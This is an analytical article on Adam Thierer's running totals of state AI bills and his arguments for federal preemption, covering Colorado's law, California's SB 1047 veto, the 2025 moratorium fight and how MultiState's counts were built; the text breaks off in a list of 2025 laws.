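# Adam Thierer's Counts of State AI Bills and the Case for Federal Preemption

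## The 2024 session: Colorado, SB 1047 and the first totals

Adam Thierer is an American technology-policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, D.C. Since 2024 he has argued that the states are producing a "patchwork" of AI rules, meaning differing requirements that a company operating nationwide must satisfy at once, and that Congress should override them. To show the size of the problem, he cites running totals of AI-related bills: almost 800 in autumn 2024, more than 1,000 in 2025 and more than 1,500 in early 2026. The totals count every bill that a tracking service files under AI, whether it would bind AI companies or only set up a committee to study them.

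### Background

The R Street Institute favours free markets and limited government. According to its page *Adam Thierer*, he has worked in digital policy since 1991 and has published books on subjects from online child safety to federalism. In an older version of the page, R Street sums up his outlook as "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try new technologies without first asking for approval. He joined R Street after 12 years at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, and had earlier worked for the Cato Institute and the Heritage Foundation.

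At least one of his 2024 totals can be traced to MultiState, which Pluribus News' *6 major AI bills passed in '24* (2024) calls a government affairs firm. MultiState sells bill tracking and advertises analysts who review and categorise every piece of legislation for clients. Such a firm has good reason to include bills of doubtful relevance, since a client would rather discard an irrelevant bill than miss a relevant one.

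Nearly every state legislature has two chambers. A member introduces a bill in one of them, a committee considers it or takes no action, and both chambers must pass it before the governor signs or vetoes it. A bill is pending while it can still pass. When a session ends, most unfinished bills die, though some states carry them over into a second year. Few bills advance far. Domm (2024), a legal researcher at the tracking company Regology, followed 390 AI-related state and federal bills from January to April 2024. By the end of April, 311 had not left their first chamber, 36 had moved to the second, 12 had passed both, 5 awaited a governor's signature and 26 were law.

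Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can use this power to displace state rules across a whole field, with or without a federal rule to replace them. Lawyers call this federal preemption, and Thierer wants it for much of AI.

### Spring 2024: the first totals and the Colorado law

As the 2024 sessions opened, MultiState's Max Rieper put the number of AI bills at 170 in 18 states, including some carried over from 2023, according to Pluribus News' *Hundreds of AI bills introduced in states*. By mid-February, states were introducing 50 a week, according to Axios' *States are introducing 50 AI-related bills per week* (2024). The Axios article also reported that states had introduced 191 such bills by September 2023, of which only 14 became law. Thierer was already calling for a federal response. On the Technology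 Liberation Front blog, he described a column he had written for The Hill in January as a warning about "mountains of parochial tech mandates".

On 24 April 2024, Thierer reported in the R Street Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* that 685 AI bills were pending across the country. Of these, 102 were federal, which leaves 583 for the states. He credited the count to "one tracking system", which he did not name. Soon afterwards, an article that R Street excerpted under the title *Applying the Precautionary Principle to AI Will Kill Tech Progress* cited him for "over 500 state AI regulation bills", wording that implies every bill filed under AI would regulate it.

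On 17 May Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed SB24-205, which aims to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", or biased outcomes when organisations use AI in important decisions such as hiring. The law places duties on developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them in their business. These duties, which include impact assessments and disclosures to consumers, were due to begin in February 2026, according to Consumer Reports' *State AI Legislation Tracker* (2024). Only the state attorney general can enforce them. The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, and because each affected consumer counts separately, JD Supra's *AI Legislative and Regulatory Efforts* calculates that penalties could reach $1 million with 50 consumers affected.

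Polis expressed so many doubts in his signing statement that Thierer thought it read more like a veto notice. Three days later, Thierer made the statement central to his case for preemption in the R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*. The governor had written that the law would "create a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI", and that he worried about its effect on the industry. He had also asked for a "cohesive federal approach" that would "limit and preempt varied compliance burdens on innovators". Thierer predicted that other legislatures would copy Colorado. He gave no bill total this time, saying only that the number of state and local measures was "exploding".

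Polis's statement is good evidence that the wish for preemption crossed party lines. It is much weaker evidence of the harm a patchwork of state laws causes, because the law was almost two years from taking effect and Polis was forecasting. He also judged the final version's guardrails and long timeline adequate, and signed it. One of his complaints, that the law regulated the results of AI use regardless of intent, is in tension with Thierer's view that regulation should look at outcomes. Thierer's answer was that officials should use existing laws and agencies to pursue actual cases of discrimination, rather than make companies search for it in advance.

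### The learning period moratorium

Thierer turned the complaint into a proposal on 29 May, in the R Street Institute's *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*. He asked Congress to pause certain kinds of new AI regulation while lawmakers found out which problems needed it. The moratorium would have

- blocked any new general-purpose AI regulator;
- ruled out new licensing schemes;
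- blocked "open-ended algorithmic liability";
- preempted "confusing" state and local measures that got in the way of a competitive national market.

Existing law, including civil rights, consumer protection and intellectual property law, would have stayed in force during the pause, and agencies could still have filled gaps. Thierer accepted that states would need to keep some of their traditional authority, in areas such as education, insurance and law enforcement. He admitted that separating federal from state authority would be hard, because AI touches almost every field. If a national framework proved untenable, he wanted the states to agree on light rules among themselves, perhaps through compacts. He did not say in the piece how long the pause should last.

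Thierer cited earlier technology laws as precedents and acknowledged that they had worked unevenly. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 barred states from blocking entry into telecommunications and told the Federal Communications Commission to refrain from regulating in some cases, an instruction that in his view the commission mostly ignores. He thought more highly of the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which restrained taxes on online commerce, and of a 2004 law that shielded commercial human spaceflight from early federal rules. The tax law is a mixed precedent for anyone proposing a temporary pause, since Congress made it permanent in 2016.

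The journalist Gideon Lichfield (2025), in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, read the moratorium as covering only rules that constrain developers, which would make it much narrower than the version House Republicans took up in 2025. Three of the four provisions fit that reading fairly well, but it is generous because the clause on "confusing" state measures has no such limit, and Thierer's leading example of a bad state law was Colorado's, which also binds deployers.

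The proposal opened with a new total, "over 700 federal and state AI legislative proposals", which Thierer said threatened to drown innovators in "a tsunami of red tape". More than 100 of these were in Congress, so about 600 were in the states. The source of this total can be traced because Thierer repeated the proposal before Congress's Joint Economic Committee on 4 June, and the written testimony in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (Thierer 2024) reprints the piece with its links written out. MultiState's AI legislation page appears twice near the top of the list of links, at the point corresponding to the sentence with the total. At about this time, Pluribus News reported that MultiState was tracking nearly 650 state bills, of which 55 had become law.

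On the day of the testimony, Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation?* (2024) drew the opposite lesson from Congress's inaction. It argued that California's legislation only had to be better than having no federal law, not a complete substitute for one.

### SB 1047 and the veto

California's SB 1047 was a frontier model bill, meaning it placed safety duties on developers of the most powerful AI models. Kohler and Klaus (2024) describe its requirements in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*. Developers would have had to publish and follow a written safety and security protocol, and take "reasonable care" to avoid causing or enabling catastrophes such as chemical or biological weapons, mass casualties or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would also have had to build in a way to shut their models down, commission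 a yearly outside audit and file yearly statements of compliance.

Supporters of SB 1047 answered the charge of overregulation by saying that most leading developers had already voluntarily promised to do much of what the bill required. Opponents called the dangers fanciful and worried that the bill would hurt open-source developers and California's competitiveness. Their argument closest to Thierer's was that the bill would lead to a tangle of overlapping state rules.

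The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Kohler and Klaus report that he endorsed its safety aims but wanted a different approach. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, though smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Newsom did not adopt the patchwork argument. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress failed to act, provided it was based on evidence.

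The R Street Institute published Thierer's retrospective, *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism*, the next day. He quoted Newsom's message with approval, including its concern for innovation and its call for policy "rooted in science and fact", but not the passage about California acting alone. He objected mainly that SB 1047 regulated models instead of uses. He wrote that it treated building a powerful system as risky in itself, whereas the law should address particular applications once they create provable risks. Aviation, drug and road-safety regulators already work this way, and people can also sue over harm in court. He also objected that the bill reached companies outside California, so a few similar laws elsewhere would be enough to create a "compliance nightmare" nationwide.

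Kohler and Klaus also start from the courts but reach a different conclusion. They point out that developers already owe others reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, so the amended bill would largely have spelled out how to meet an existing duty. If they are right, the veto spared developers less than Thierer supposed and left them to guess what a court would expect of them.

Near the end of the piece, Thierer wrote that "almost 800 AI-related bills are being considered across the United States today", a figure that later totals would build on. He did not name a tracker. That month MultiState's *Summer School* reported 694 state bills. Adding the 102 federal bills from Thierer's April outlook gives 796, which may be how he reached his total. He took it as a sign of "an unprecedented degree of political interest", a claim that a count of bills can support.

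He expected model safety to become mainly a federal matter, handled through the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its new AI Safety Institute. He expected the states to turn to algorithmic discrimination bills like Colorado's law and a Connecticut bill that had narrowly failed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *U.S. Legislation Report* found that rules for AI in consequential decisions were already the most common approach among state lawmakers seeking to regulate the technology. MultiState noted that Texas legislators had questioned witnesses about using Colorado's law as a template. But Consumer Reports counted only 20 bills in 2024 that focused on automated decisions, and two became law, in Colorado and Illinois.

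The forecast also exposed a gap in the case against SB 1047. The objection to regulating models does not apply to bills like Colorado's, which regulate how AI is used, as Thierer said regulation should. He conceded that these bills were "very different" and opposed them instead for the cost of mandatory assessments and audits.

### The ALEC model bill

With Congress idle, Thierer also looked for something the states could do themselves. According to his running list of publications (Thierer 2022), he and Neil Chilson published *A Sensible Approach to State AI Policy* on the blog of the Federalist Society's Regulatory Transparency Project on 9 October 2024. It later appeared on R Street's website. Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, works at the libertarian Abundance Institute.

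The R Street Institute's copy of *A Sensible Approach to State AI Policy* said that states had passed 80 AI-related measures and that 762 were pending in 45 states, "according to one legislative tracking system", which it again did not name. The 80 and the 45 match MultiState's September figures, but the 762 does not. Most legislatures had finished for the year by then, so few of the pending bills could still pass. The paper also drew a stronger conclusion from the count than Thierer had nine days before. It said the number showed unprecedented interest "in preemptively regulating" a technology, and went straight on to the burden that "the sheer volume of new mandates" would place on startups. But Tech Policy Press' *The Coming Year of AI Regulation in the States* judged the great majority of the year's enactments, apart from Colorado's law and a California transparency law, "fairly anodyne",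 with deepfake protections and study committees as typical cases.

Their remedy was a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of more than 2,000 state legislators that drafts bills for its members to introduce in their own states. ALEC's *2026 State AI Policy Toolkit* (2026) says the group promotes "limited government, free markets, and federalism". The bill would create a state office to coordinate AI policy and look for needless barriers and real gaps in existing law. Agencies would list the AI they use, and the state would list the regulations that affect AI. A "Learning Laboratory", similar to one already running in Utah, would let companies test products under agreements that relax particular rules for a set time and number of users.

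Chilson and Thierer still wanted a national policy but thought Congress was unlikely to produce one soon, which left the ALEC bill as "the best option for states". The bill fits the fallback in the May proposal, which was light rules that the states would harmonise among themselves. It also shows how little readers can learn about regulation from a raw total, because a tracker would count it like any other AI bill in each state that took it up.

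Some state lawmakers shared the worry about inconsistency. John Albers, a Republican who chaired Georgia's Senate study committee on AI, told colleagues that state action sometimes produces "50 versions of something", which he thought not necessarily good for consumers or businesses. Others were trying to prevent it: MultiState described a bipartisan group of legislators from many states, led by Senator James Maroney of Connecticut, that met by video every other week. For Thierer this was small comfort, as Maroney was the sponsor of the Connecticut bill. At a Cato Institute forum in December he predicted that the "mother of all patchworks" would keep growing in 2025, according to a press report that R Street excerpted as *What is Donald Trump's position on artificial intelligence?*

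## The 2025 session: from 900 bills to 1,000 and the moratorium fight

Most state legislatures begin their sessions in January, and by late March 2025 Thierer was citing a larger total. He wrote for the R Street Institute that the year had already produced "900-plus AI-related legislative proposals", or "roughly 12 per day". He added that most were state measures and that most sought "to impose new regulations on algorithmic systems".

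The piece was about what he considered good news. On 24 March Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed HB 2094, an algorithmic discrimination bill covering developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI. Youngkin thought its framework was too rigid for a fast-moving industry and especially hard on small firms without legal departments. Thierer cited an estimate by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, that complying with the bill would have cost AI developers nearly $30 million. Ten days before the veto, the Texas Republican Giovanni Capriglione had introduced HB 149, a rewrite of an earlier Texas bill that closely resembled Virginia's. The rewrite dropped the earlier bill's heaviest duties, and Texas adopted it that summer. The law bans the intentional use of AI to discriminate and lets the state attorney general demand information about a company's systems, according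 to the law firm Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025).

Thierer saw the two events as a possible turning point. They also suggest that states can correct themselves without Congress, since a governor stopped one bill and a sponsor rewrote the other after wide opposition. Neither change would show up in a count of introduced bills. Thierer still concluded that Congress had to pursue a national framework, "even if federal preemption proves challenging".

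On 3 April, in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) told a House working group on data privacy that legislators had introduced more than 900 AI-related bills by the end of March, compared with 743 in all of 2024. California had more than 30 AI regulatory bills pending and New York more than 100 AI bills. He asked Congress to preempt state rules that impinged on interstate commerce or, if it could not agree on how far preemption should go, to adopt his learning period moratorium.

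On 9 May, Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, published *1,000 AI Bills* by Thierer and Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas. They wrote that "one thousand artificial intelligence (AI) bills have already been introduced" in just over four months, or "almost eight" a day (Frazier and Thierer, 2025). The daily rate had dropped by a third since March, as one would expect once states' deadlines for filing new bills began to pass.

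### The argument for preemption

The Lawfare article is the fullest statement of Thierer's case that year. He argues that legislators are introducing AI bills in unprecedented numbers and that most of these bills would regulate AI before it has done any harm. He also argues that the bills' definitions conflict, that large states' rules reach beyond their borders, and that small firms bear the cost, and he concludes that Congress must act.

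Frazier and Thierer called the level of legislative interest in AI unprecedented compared with earlier technologies, though they gave no count of bills on the internet or any other technology. The claim is plausible, and the April comparison with 2024 shows rapid growth. But companies have to comply only with bills that become law. Frazier and Thierer conceded that "not all of these AI bills will pass", but replied that some important measures were already in force and others were advancing rapidly.

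The argument then depends on what the bills would do. Frazier and Thierer wrote that "many" of the state bills would impose new regulatory obligations, and a little later that "most" would regulate preemptively "in some fashion", but they gave no breakdown to support either claim. They concentrated on frontier model bills, which had returned in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts after the veto of SB 1047, and on algorithmic discrimination bills like Colorado's. They argued that both kinds treat innovators as guilty until proven innocent, although existing law already offers remedies if harm occurs. They acknowledged that AI had often "amplified and accelerated" such harms, and mentioned deepfakes and a lawsuit over a young user's suicide. Those examples make it harder to dismiss state bills on chatbots or deepfakes as a response to hypothetical dangers, but they do less to justify compulsory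 bias audits.

Frazier and Thierer also liked some state bills, including those that would promote the use of AI in government. They called "the wisest" those that would study how government bodies use AI or whether the state was equipped to respond to it. They praised Montana's "right to compute" law, signed on 21 April, which protects public access to computing resources, and Utah's programme of regulatory relief. Like the ALEC model bill, such measures add to the total number of AI bills even though Thierer supports them.

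They complained that terms such as "reasonable care", "high-risk" and "consequential decisions" were too open-ended, and that states defined "developer", "deployer" and even "artificial intelligence" differently. Only the second complaint is about a patchwork, because a vague term would cause the same trouble in a federal law. The charge of inconsistency also fits awkwardly with Thierer's account of where the discrimination bills came from. He traced them to the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group (a different body from the tracking firm MultiState), a coalition of lawmakers from more than 45 states that was trying to write one consensus bill for every legislature to use. In March he had called the results "copycat bills". States can still amend the copies in different ways, but the coalition's work towards common wording partly remedies the problem he described.

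The argument about reach is strongest for frontier models. Many leading developers are in California, so a California safety law would in effect govern products used nationwide. Frazier and Thierer's other example was New York's proposed RAISE Act, which would have required a yearly third-party inspection of the AI developers it covered. If a handful of states passed similar laws, they wrote, developers would have to find separate auditors and meet different standards in each state. This is a concrete account of how a patchwork would do damage, and it doesn't depend on the count of 1,000 bills, because a few laws would be enough.

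Small firms matter to the argument because they cannot spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over large revenues. The article relied on Polis's signing statement and on Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in such companies, which warned that a patchwork would "cripple Little Tech". The argument is stronger against discrimination bills, which can reach any business that uses AI in hiring or lending, than against bills aimed at the most powerful models. Sam Altman, the head of the leading developer OpenAI, had also told a Senate committee the day before the article appeared that having to follow 50 sets of rules would slow his company down.

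Frazier and Thierer concluded that Congress should either expressly preempt state AI rules or pause them. They were open to light federal rules later, such as minimum transparency standards for frontier models, but called these "secondary" to removing the states' powers immediately. Someone could agree with them about the burdens of a patchwork of state laws and still object to that order, because it would leave a gap of unknown length between the end of state rules and the start of federal ones.

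### The ten-year moratorium

Two days later, on 11 May, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Brett Guthrie, released his committee's part of a large budget bill. Hendrix (2025) quotes the provision in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*. For ten years, no state or local government could "enforce any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The last category covered any computer-generated score, classification or recommendation that materially influenced or replaced a human decision.

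Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, set out the exceptions. States could still enforce a law if it

- mainly removed legal obstacles to AI or helped people deploy it;
- mainly streamlined licensing, permitting or zoning in a way that aided AI;
- set requirements that federal law also imposed, or that applied equally to comparable systems without AI;
- charged only reasonable, cost-based fees, on the same terms for AI and comparable systems.

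The moratorium would therefore have left in place a general ban on deceptive business practices but blocked an audit requirement that applied only to AI hiring tools. Frazier and Thierer admitted that the text did not define "regulating" and that courts might have to settle its limits.

Hendrix credits Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, with noticing that Ted Cruz of Texas, the idea's main supporter in the Senate, was using Thierer's phrase "learning period". Thierer said in an interview excerpted in the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back* that he had floated the idea in 2024 but had written none of the bill's language. His proposal would have restrained new federal rules as well as state ones, whereas the House text left Congress and federal agencies free to act. In a post on X he described the House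 provision as a moratorium on "NEW" state enactments, but its ban on enforcing "any" state AI law would also have suspended laws already passed, unless an exception applied.

The committee approved the budget bill on 14 May in a party-line vote of 30 to 24. A week later, the day before the full House voted, Thierer testified to one of the committee's subcommittees. In *Testimony, Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"*, he cited "over 1,000 AI-related bills already introduced less than five months into 2025". He asked members to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage facing "hundreds of different regulatory definitions, compliance requirements, bureaucratic hurdles, and liability threats". An entrepreneur would face that many only if a large share of the thousand bills became law, which he did not predict. The Washington Times (2025) presented the total as the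 background to the debate and attributed it to an analysis the committee had reviewed, but gave the period as "the last calendar year".

As the figure spread, some writers blurred the difference between bills introduced, bills pending and laws enacted. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, said that the introduction of over a thousand bills had "created a fragmented regulatory landscape", as if the bills were already in force. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* put the number at about 1,000 "regulatory AI bills enacted or pending". Thierer usually said that the bills had been introduced, but in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* he described over 1,000 measures as "now pending" and warned of the "Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks". On 30 June, the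 R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* described them as "over 1,000 AI-related laws popping up across the nation".

The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025) reported a smaller number, nearly 600 draft bills "to regulate" AI in 45 states that year. The count came from the Transparency Coalition, a group that tracks state AI bills and wants more regulation.

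Opponents of the moratorium saw the same burst of legislation as a reason to let the states continue. The advocacy group Public Citizen pointed to state laws and bills on deepfakes, election disinformation and AI companions as protections that people would lose. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in the California Assembly, said that Congress had repeatedly failed to regulate the internet, social media and privacy, and would fail again on AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and one of the moratorium's main defenders, replied that state consumer protection laws would survive as long as they did not single out AI. He also agreed that Congress had to "get its act together", and said that nobody wanted the pause to last ten years. The two sides disagreed largely about whether Congress would ever write its own rules, which a count of state bills does not help predict.

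### Defeat in the Senate

The House passed the budget bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. Republicans were using reconciliation, which allows the Senate to pass budget measures by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most contested bills need. The Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions from these measures if they are not mainly about the budget. A plain ban on enforcing state AI laws was vulnerable under that rule, so Cruz's version would have required states to pause their AI rules to remain eligible for additional federal broadband funding. Thierer thought this "probably makes it more palatable under the Byrd rule", according to the R Street Institute's *US Senate committee pitches AI law moratorium linked to state broadband funding*. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on such questions, agreed that it complied.

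The two sides disagreed about how much money was at stake. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that under the Senate version, states that regulated AI would have lost access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said the revised language still held $42 billion in broadband funding "hostage", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

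Opposition to the moratorium crossed party lines. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, for Now* lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. Thierer had told the House about Democratic governors who shared his worries. One of them, Polis, backed the moratorium, although a spokesman said he would prefer one lasting two to four years. The Republican governors' opposition shows that such endorsements poorly predicted where state officials would stand on the moratorium.

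Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and leading critic of the pause, then agreed with Cruz to cut it to five years and exempt state laws on matters such as child safety online and people's rights over their name and likeness, according to Axios' *Blackburn, Cruz reach AI pause deal* (2025). The exemptions protected a law only if it placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics feared that this condition would cancel them out. Thierer defended the compromise on 30 June. He expected the opposite problem, that states would present AI regulations as general laws, which were also exempt.

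By that night Blackburn had abandoned the deal. MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* quotes her statement that the provision could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The margin overstates the hostility to preemption, because Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once its defeat was certain. The rest of the budget bill became law three days later, and Guthrie promised to keep working for preemption.

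Thierer wrote that the defeat would "hobble" the country's ability to compete internationally. Winters and Weiland (2025), in *Debunking The Deregulators*, quote his forecast that California and New York would now lead in shaping national AI policy. He developed that point in his next appearance before Congress.

### The September plan

On 18 September a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" The chairman, Darrell Issa, a California Republican, opened by warning of "in the neighborhood of a thousand pieces of legislation spread over fifty States" (House Judiciary Committee, *AI at a Crossroads*, 2025). In his written statement, Thierer put the total at "more than 1,000 AI-related bills already pending across the nation" (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, 2025). In a footnote, he cited the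 Lawfare article he had written with Frazier in May, which named no tracker. He also counted almost 50 measures pending in California and over 130 in New York.

Thierer's emphasis had moved from the number of states to the influence of two of them, California and New York. He told the subcommittee that Sacramento and Albany "should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation", since companies everywhere would have to meet the most aggressive state's standard. This differs from the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, because a company that follows California's rules nationwide faces one demanding standard instead of 50 conflicting ones. The objection is then that voters in other states had no say in that standard. This may be the better argument for federal action on frontier models, but the national bill total doesn't support it.

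Thierer said that Congress could try the moratorium again or preempt particular kinds of state law. His plan for the second option was narrower than the House provision but had no expiry date.

Under Thierer's proposal, Congress would first override state regulation of frontier models and the companies that build them. He argued that such rules affect people in other states, and that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence to judge the risks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, would handle oversight, and Congress could give them more authority and money to do it.

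The plan would also override state laws that required audits or impact assessments to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Only the federal government could impose such requirements. States could still act against discrimination after it happened, using laws that apply to everyone. For other subjects, such as child safety, the plan offered coordination instead of preemption, with a standing federal working group to help states agree on definitions and standards.

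States would keep their general consumer protection, civil rights and data security laws. They could also still regulate AI in policing, education and elections, run programmes like Utah's, and pass "right to compute" laws. A state bill on police use of facial recognition or on AI in schools would therefore count towards the thousand but largely stay within the state's authority. Thierer wanted Congress to override only some of the thousand bills, and he did not say how many.

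He drew the line between developing AI, which would be a federal matter, and using it, which states could police. His treatment of discrimination bills does not quite follow that line. Colorado's law binds deployers as well as developers, and an employer that assesses its hiring software for bias is checking its own use of AI. The plan fits better with a distinction between rules that apply before harm occurs and remedies that apply afterward.

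Hank Johnson, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, warned that preempting state AI laws would also remove those common-law remedies unless Congress wrote an explicit exception. People harmed by a product often sue under common law, the body of rules that judges have built up through past cases, and families were already bringing such claims against chatbot companies. Johnson pointed out that the Supreme Court, in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, had read a federal ban on differing state "requirements" as covering common-law duties too. In May, Thierer had listed common-law remedies among the protections that would survive a moratorium. His September plan would preserve them only if Congress wrote that protection into the statute.

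## What the totals counted

Thierer rarely named the tracker behind his totals, but they are close to those of MultiState, which has published notes on how it counts. The firm tracks hundreds of thousands of bills for hundreds of clients with different interests. A carmaker may want to hear about bills on self-driving vehicles and a retailer about bills on facial recognition, and MultiState counts both. Its *2025 Enacted AI Laws*, last updated on 21 November 2025, describes the firm's total of AI-related bills as "an amalgamation of many different perspectives" on AI policy.

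The definition is deliberately broad. Besides bills on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), it covers study committees, "right to compute" bills, regulatory relief programmes like Utah's, and budget items for AI investment or education. MultiState interprets the rising total as a sign of "the high level of interest from policymakers", and adds that on average fewer than 15% of state bills become law. Thierer had interpreted his September 2024 total the same way.

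### State bills and federal bills

Thierer's figure of 743 bills for 2024 appears to combine state and federal bills. His April filing to the House working group, *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (Thierer, 2025), counted bills introduced "across the United States", which could include those in Congress. MultiState's public tracker page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, lists 635 state bills for 2024, of which 99 became law, and 107 bills in Congress. The total is 742, one fewer than Thierer's. MultiState has elsewhere put the number of state bills at 634, so a difference of one or two is probably due to routine record-keeping.

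The autumn 2024 totals were higher because MultiState's list was longer then. In November, MultiState's *State AI Policy* (2024) counted 692 bills in 45 states, with 111 enacted. The firm later cut 57 bills and 12 laws from those figures. Thierer's "almost 800" fits the longer list plus federal bills.

The source of the 762 measures that Chilson and Thierer described as pending in 45 states is harder to trace. If that total also included Congress's 107, the states had 655, close to the "nearly 650" that Pluribus News had reported from MultiState at midyear. Chilson and Thierer may have taken an older combined total and labelled it as a count of state bills.

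Mixing the two kinds of total distorts the growth rate. In late March 2025 the trade publication CIO Dive compared MultiState's 635 bills for 2024 with "around 921" so far in 2025, a rise of 45%. If the 921 included bills in Congress, the comparable 2024 total was 742, and the rise was 24%. Thierer's comparison with 743 was more careful. CIO Dive also noted that the consulting firm KPMG's count for 2025 was closer to 800.

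Other writers kept the federal bills in the total but described it as a count of state bills. Thierer had written in March of "AI-related legislative proposals", most of them from the states. *AI Regulations in States Shift to Pro-Innovation, Not Risk Mitigation*, from the business news site PYMNTS, credited him with saying that "state legislators" had introduced more than 900 bills. That autumn, one of Thierer's colleagues wrote in the R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* that states had introduced "1,000 different AI-related bills".

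The error is fairly small, because Congress accounted for about one bill in seven in 2024. It also shrank during 2025. By August, MultiState had counted 1,080 state bills, excluding federal bills, and the Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted 1,065. In November, Thierer cited "over 1,100" proposals from "one AI-bill tracking service" in the R Street Institute's *Congress Has Fresh Chance to Address AI Governance* (2025). MultiState's count for the states alone was then 1,136.

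### Bills per day

Thierer's "roughly 12 per day" in March was a little high. He wrote after the Virginia veto of 24 March, the 83rd day of the year, and 900 bills over 83 days is just under 11 a day. CIO Dive's "roughly 10 per day" was a little low for 921 bills. The "almost eight" a day that Frazier and Thierer gave on 9 May is correct, because 1,000 bills over 129 days is 7.8 a day.

That average obscures a sharp slowdown in new bills. Thierer's totals rose from more than 900 at the end of March to 1,000 on 9 May, an increase of at most 100 bills in 39 days, or fewer than three a day. Frazier and Thierer nevertheless wrote that almost eight new bills "have been introduced every day this year". Some legislators also file bills before a session starts. According to MultiState, Texas lawmakers were already submitting deepfake bills for the 2025 session in November 2024. A daily rate calculated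 in March or May is therefore a poor guide to the rest of the year.

### Companion bills and "pending" bills

New York and several other states use companion bills, which are matching bills filed in both chambers to produce one law. MultiState counts a New York pair as two bills when legislators introduce it and as one law if it passes. The RAISE Act, which became law at the end of 2025, counted twice in the introduced total, as Assembly Bill 6453 and Senate Bill 6953, and once in the enacted total. If all the 130-odd New York measures that Thierer cited in September had companions, they could have produced at most about 65 laws. Many bills have no companion, so the real overlap is smaller, but it still makes the introduced total too high and the share of bills that pass too low.

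Copies of a bill in different states can each become law. The Center for Tech Responsibility and ACLU (2026) used computational methods to compare 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decision systems, introduced between 2023 and mid-April 2025. They found that the proposals often "borrow and refine language from one another". A bill that borrows its text is still counted as an entirely new proposal. Shared wording would make it easier for a company to comply with two such laws, although each state's amendments would reduce that advantage.

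The word "pending" was a bigger problem than the companion bills. By September, when Thierer told the House Judiciary subcommittee that more than 1,000 bills were pending, most legislatures had adjourned for the year, according to MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025). MultiState had counted 1,080 state bills by August. Just under 11% of them were already law, which left about 960 that could still be pending. If Congress had as many bills as in 2024, adding them brings the total to just under 1,070. Thierer's statement could then be true only if fewer than about 70 state bills had died.

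That is very unlikely. Texas, for example, holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so the bills it had not passed by early June were dead. But most states run a two-year session from 2025 to 2026, as MultiState notes, and many of them, including California and New York, let members take up unfinished bills in the second year. Thierer's separate figures for those two states could fairly include bills that had stalled.

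### The laws of 2025

By 21 November, 136 of the 1,136 bills had become law. MultiState printed this share as 10%, but it is 12%. The firm found that 26 of the laws, or 19%, contained a private-sector mandate, meaning a legal duty placed on a private developer or deployer of AI. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* updated the figures after the year ended.

| MultiState's count for 2025 | 21 November | Final |
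|---|---|---|
| State bills introduced | 1,136 | 1,208 |
| Laws enacted | 136 | 144 |
| Laws on deepfakes | 65 | 67 |
| Laws with mandates only for public bodies | 19 | 22 |
| Laws with no mandate | 26 | 27 |
| Laws with a private-sector mandate | 26 | 28 |

The deepfake laws mostly restrict what people may make or share. The laws aimed at public bodies include a California measure that requires police to disclose when they have used AI to write a report. The laws with no mandate include Mississippi's law on an AI task force and Connecticut's law allowing tests of self-driving cars.

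Of the 26 laws with private-sector mandates in November, MultiState classed five as broad. Four of these were aimed at developers:

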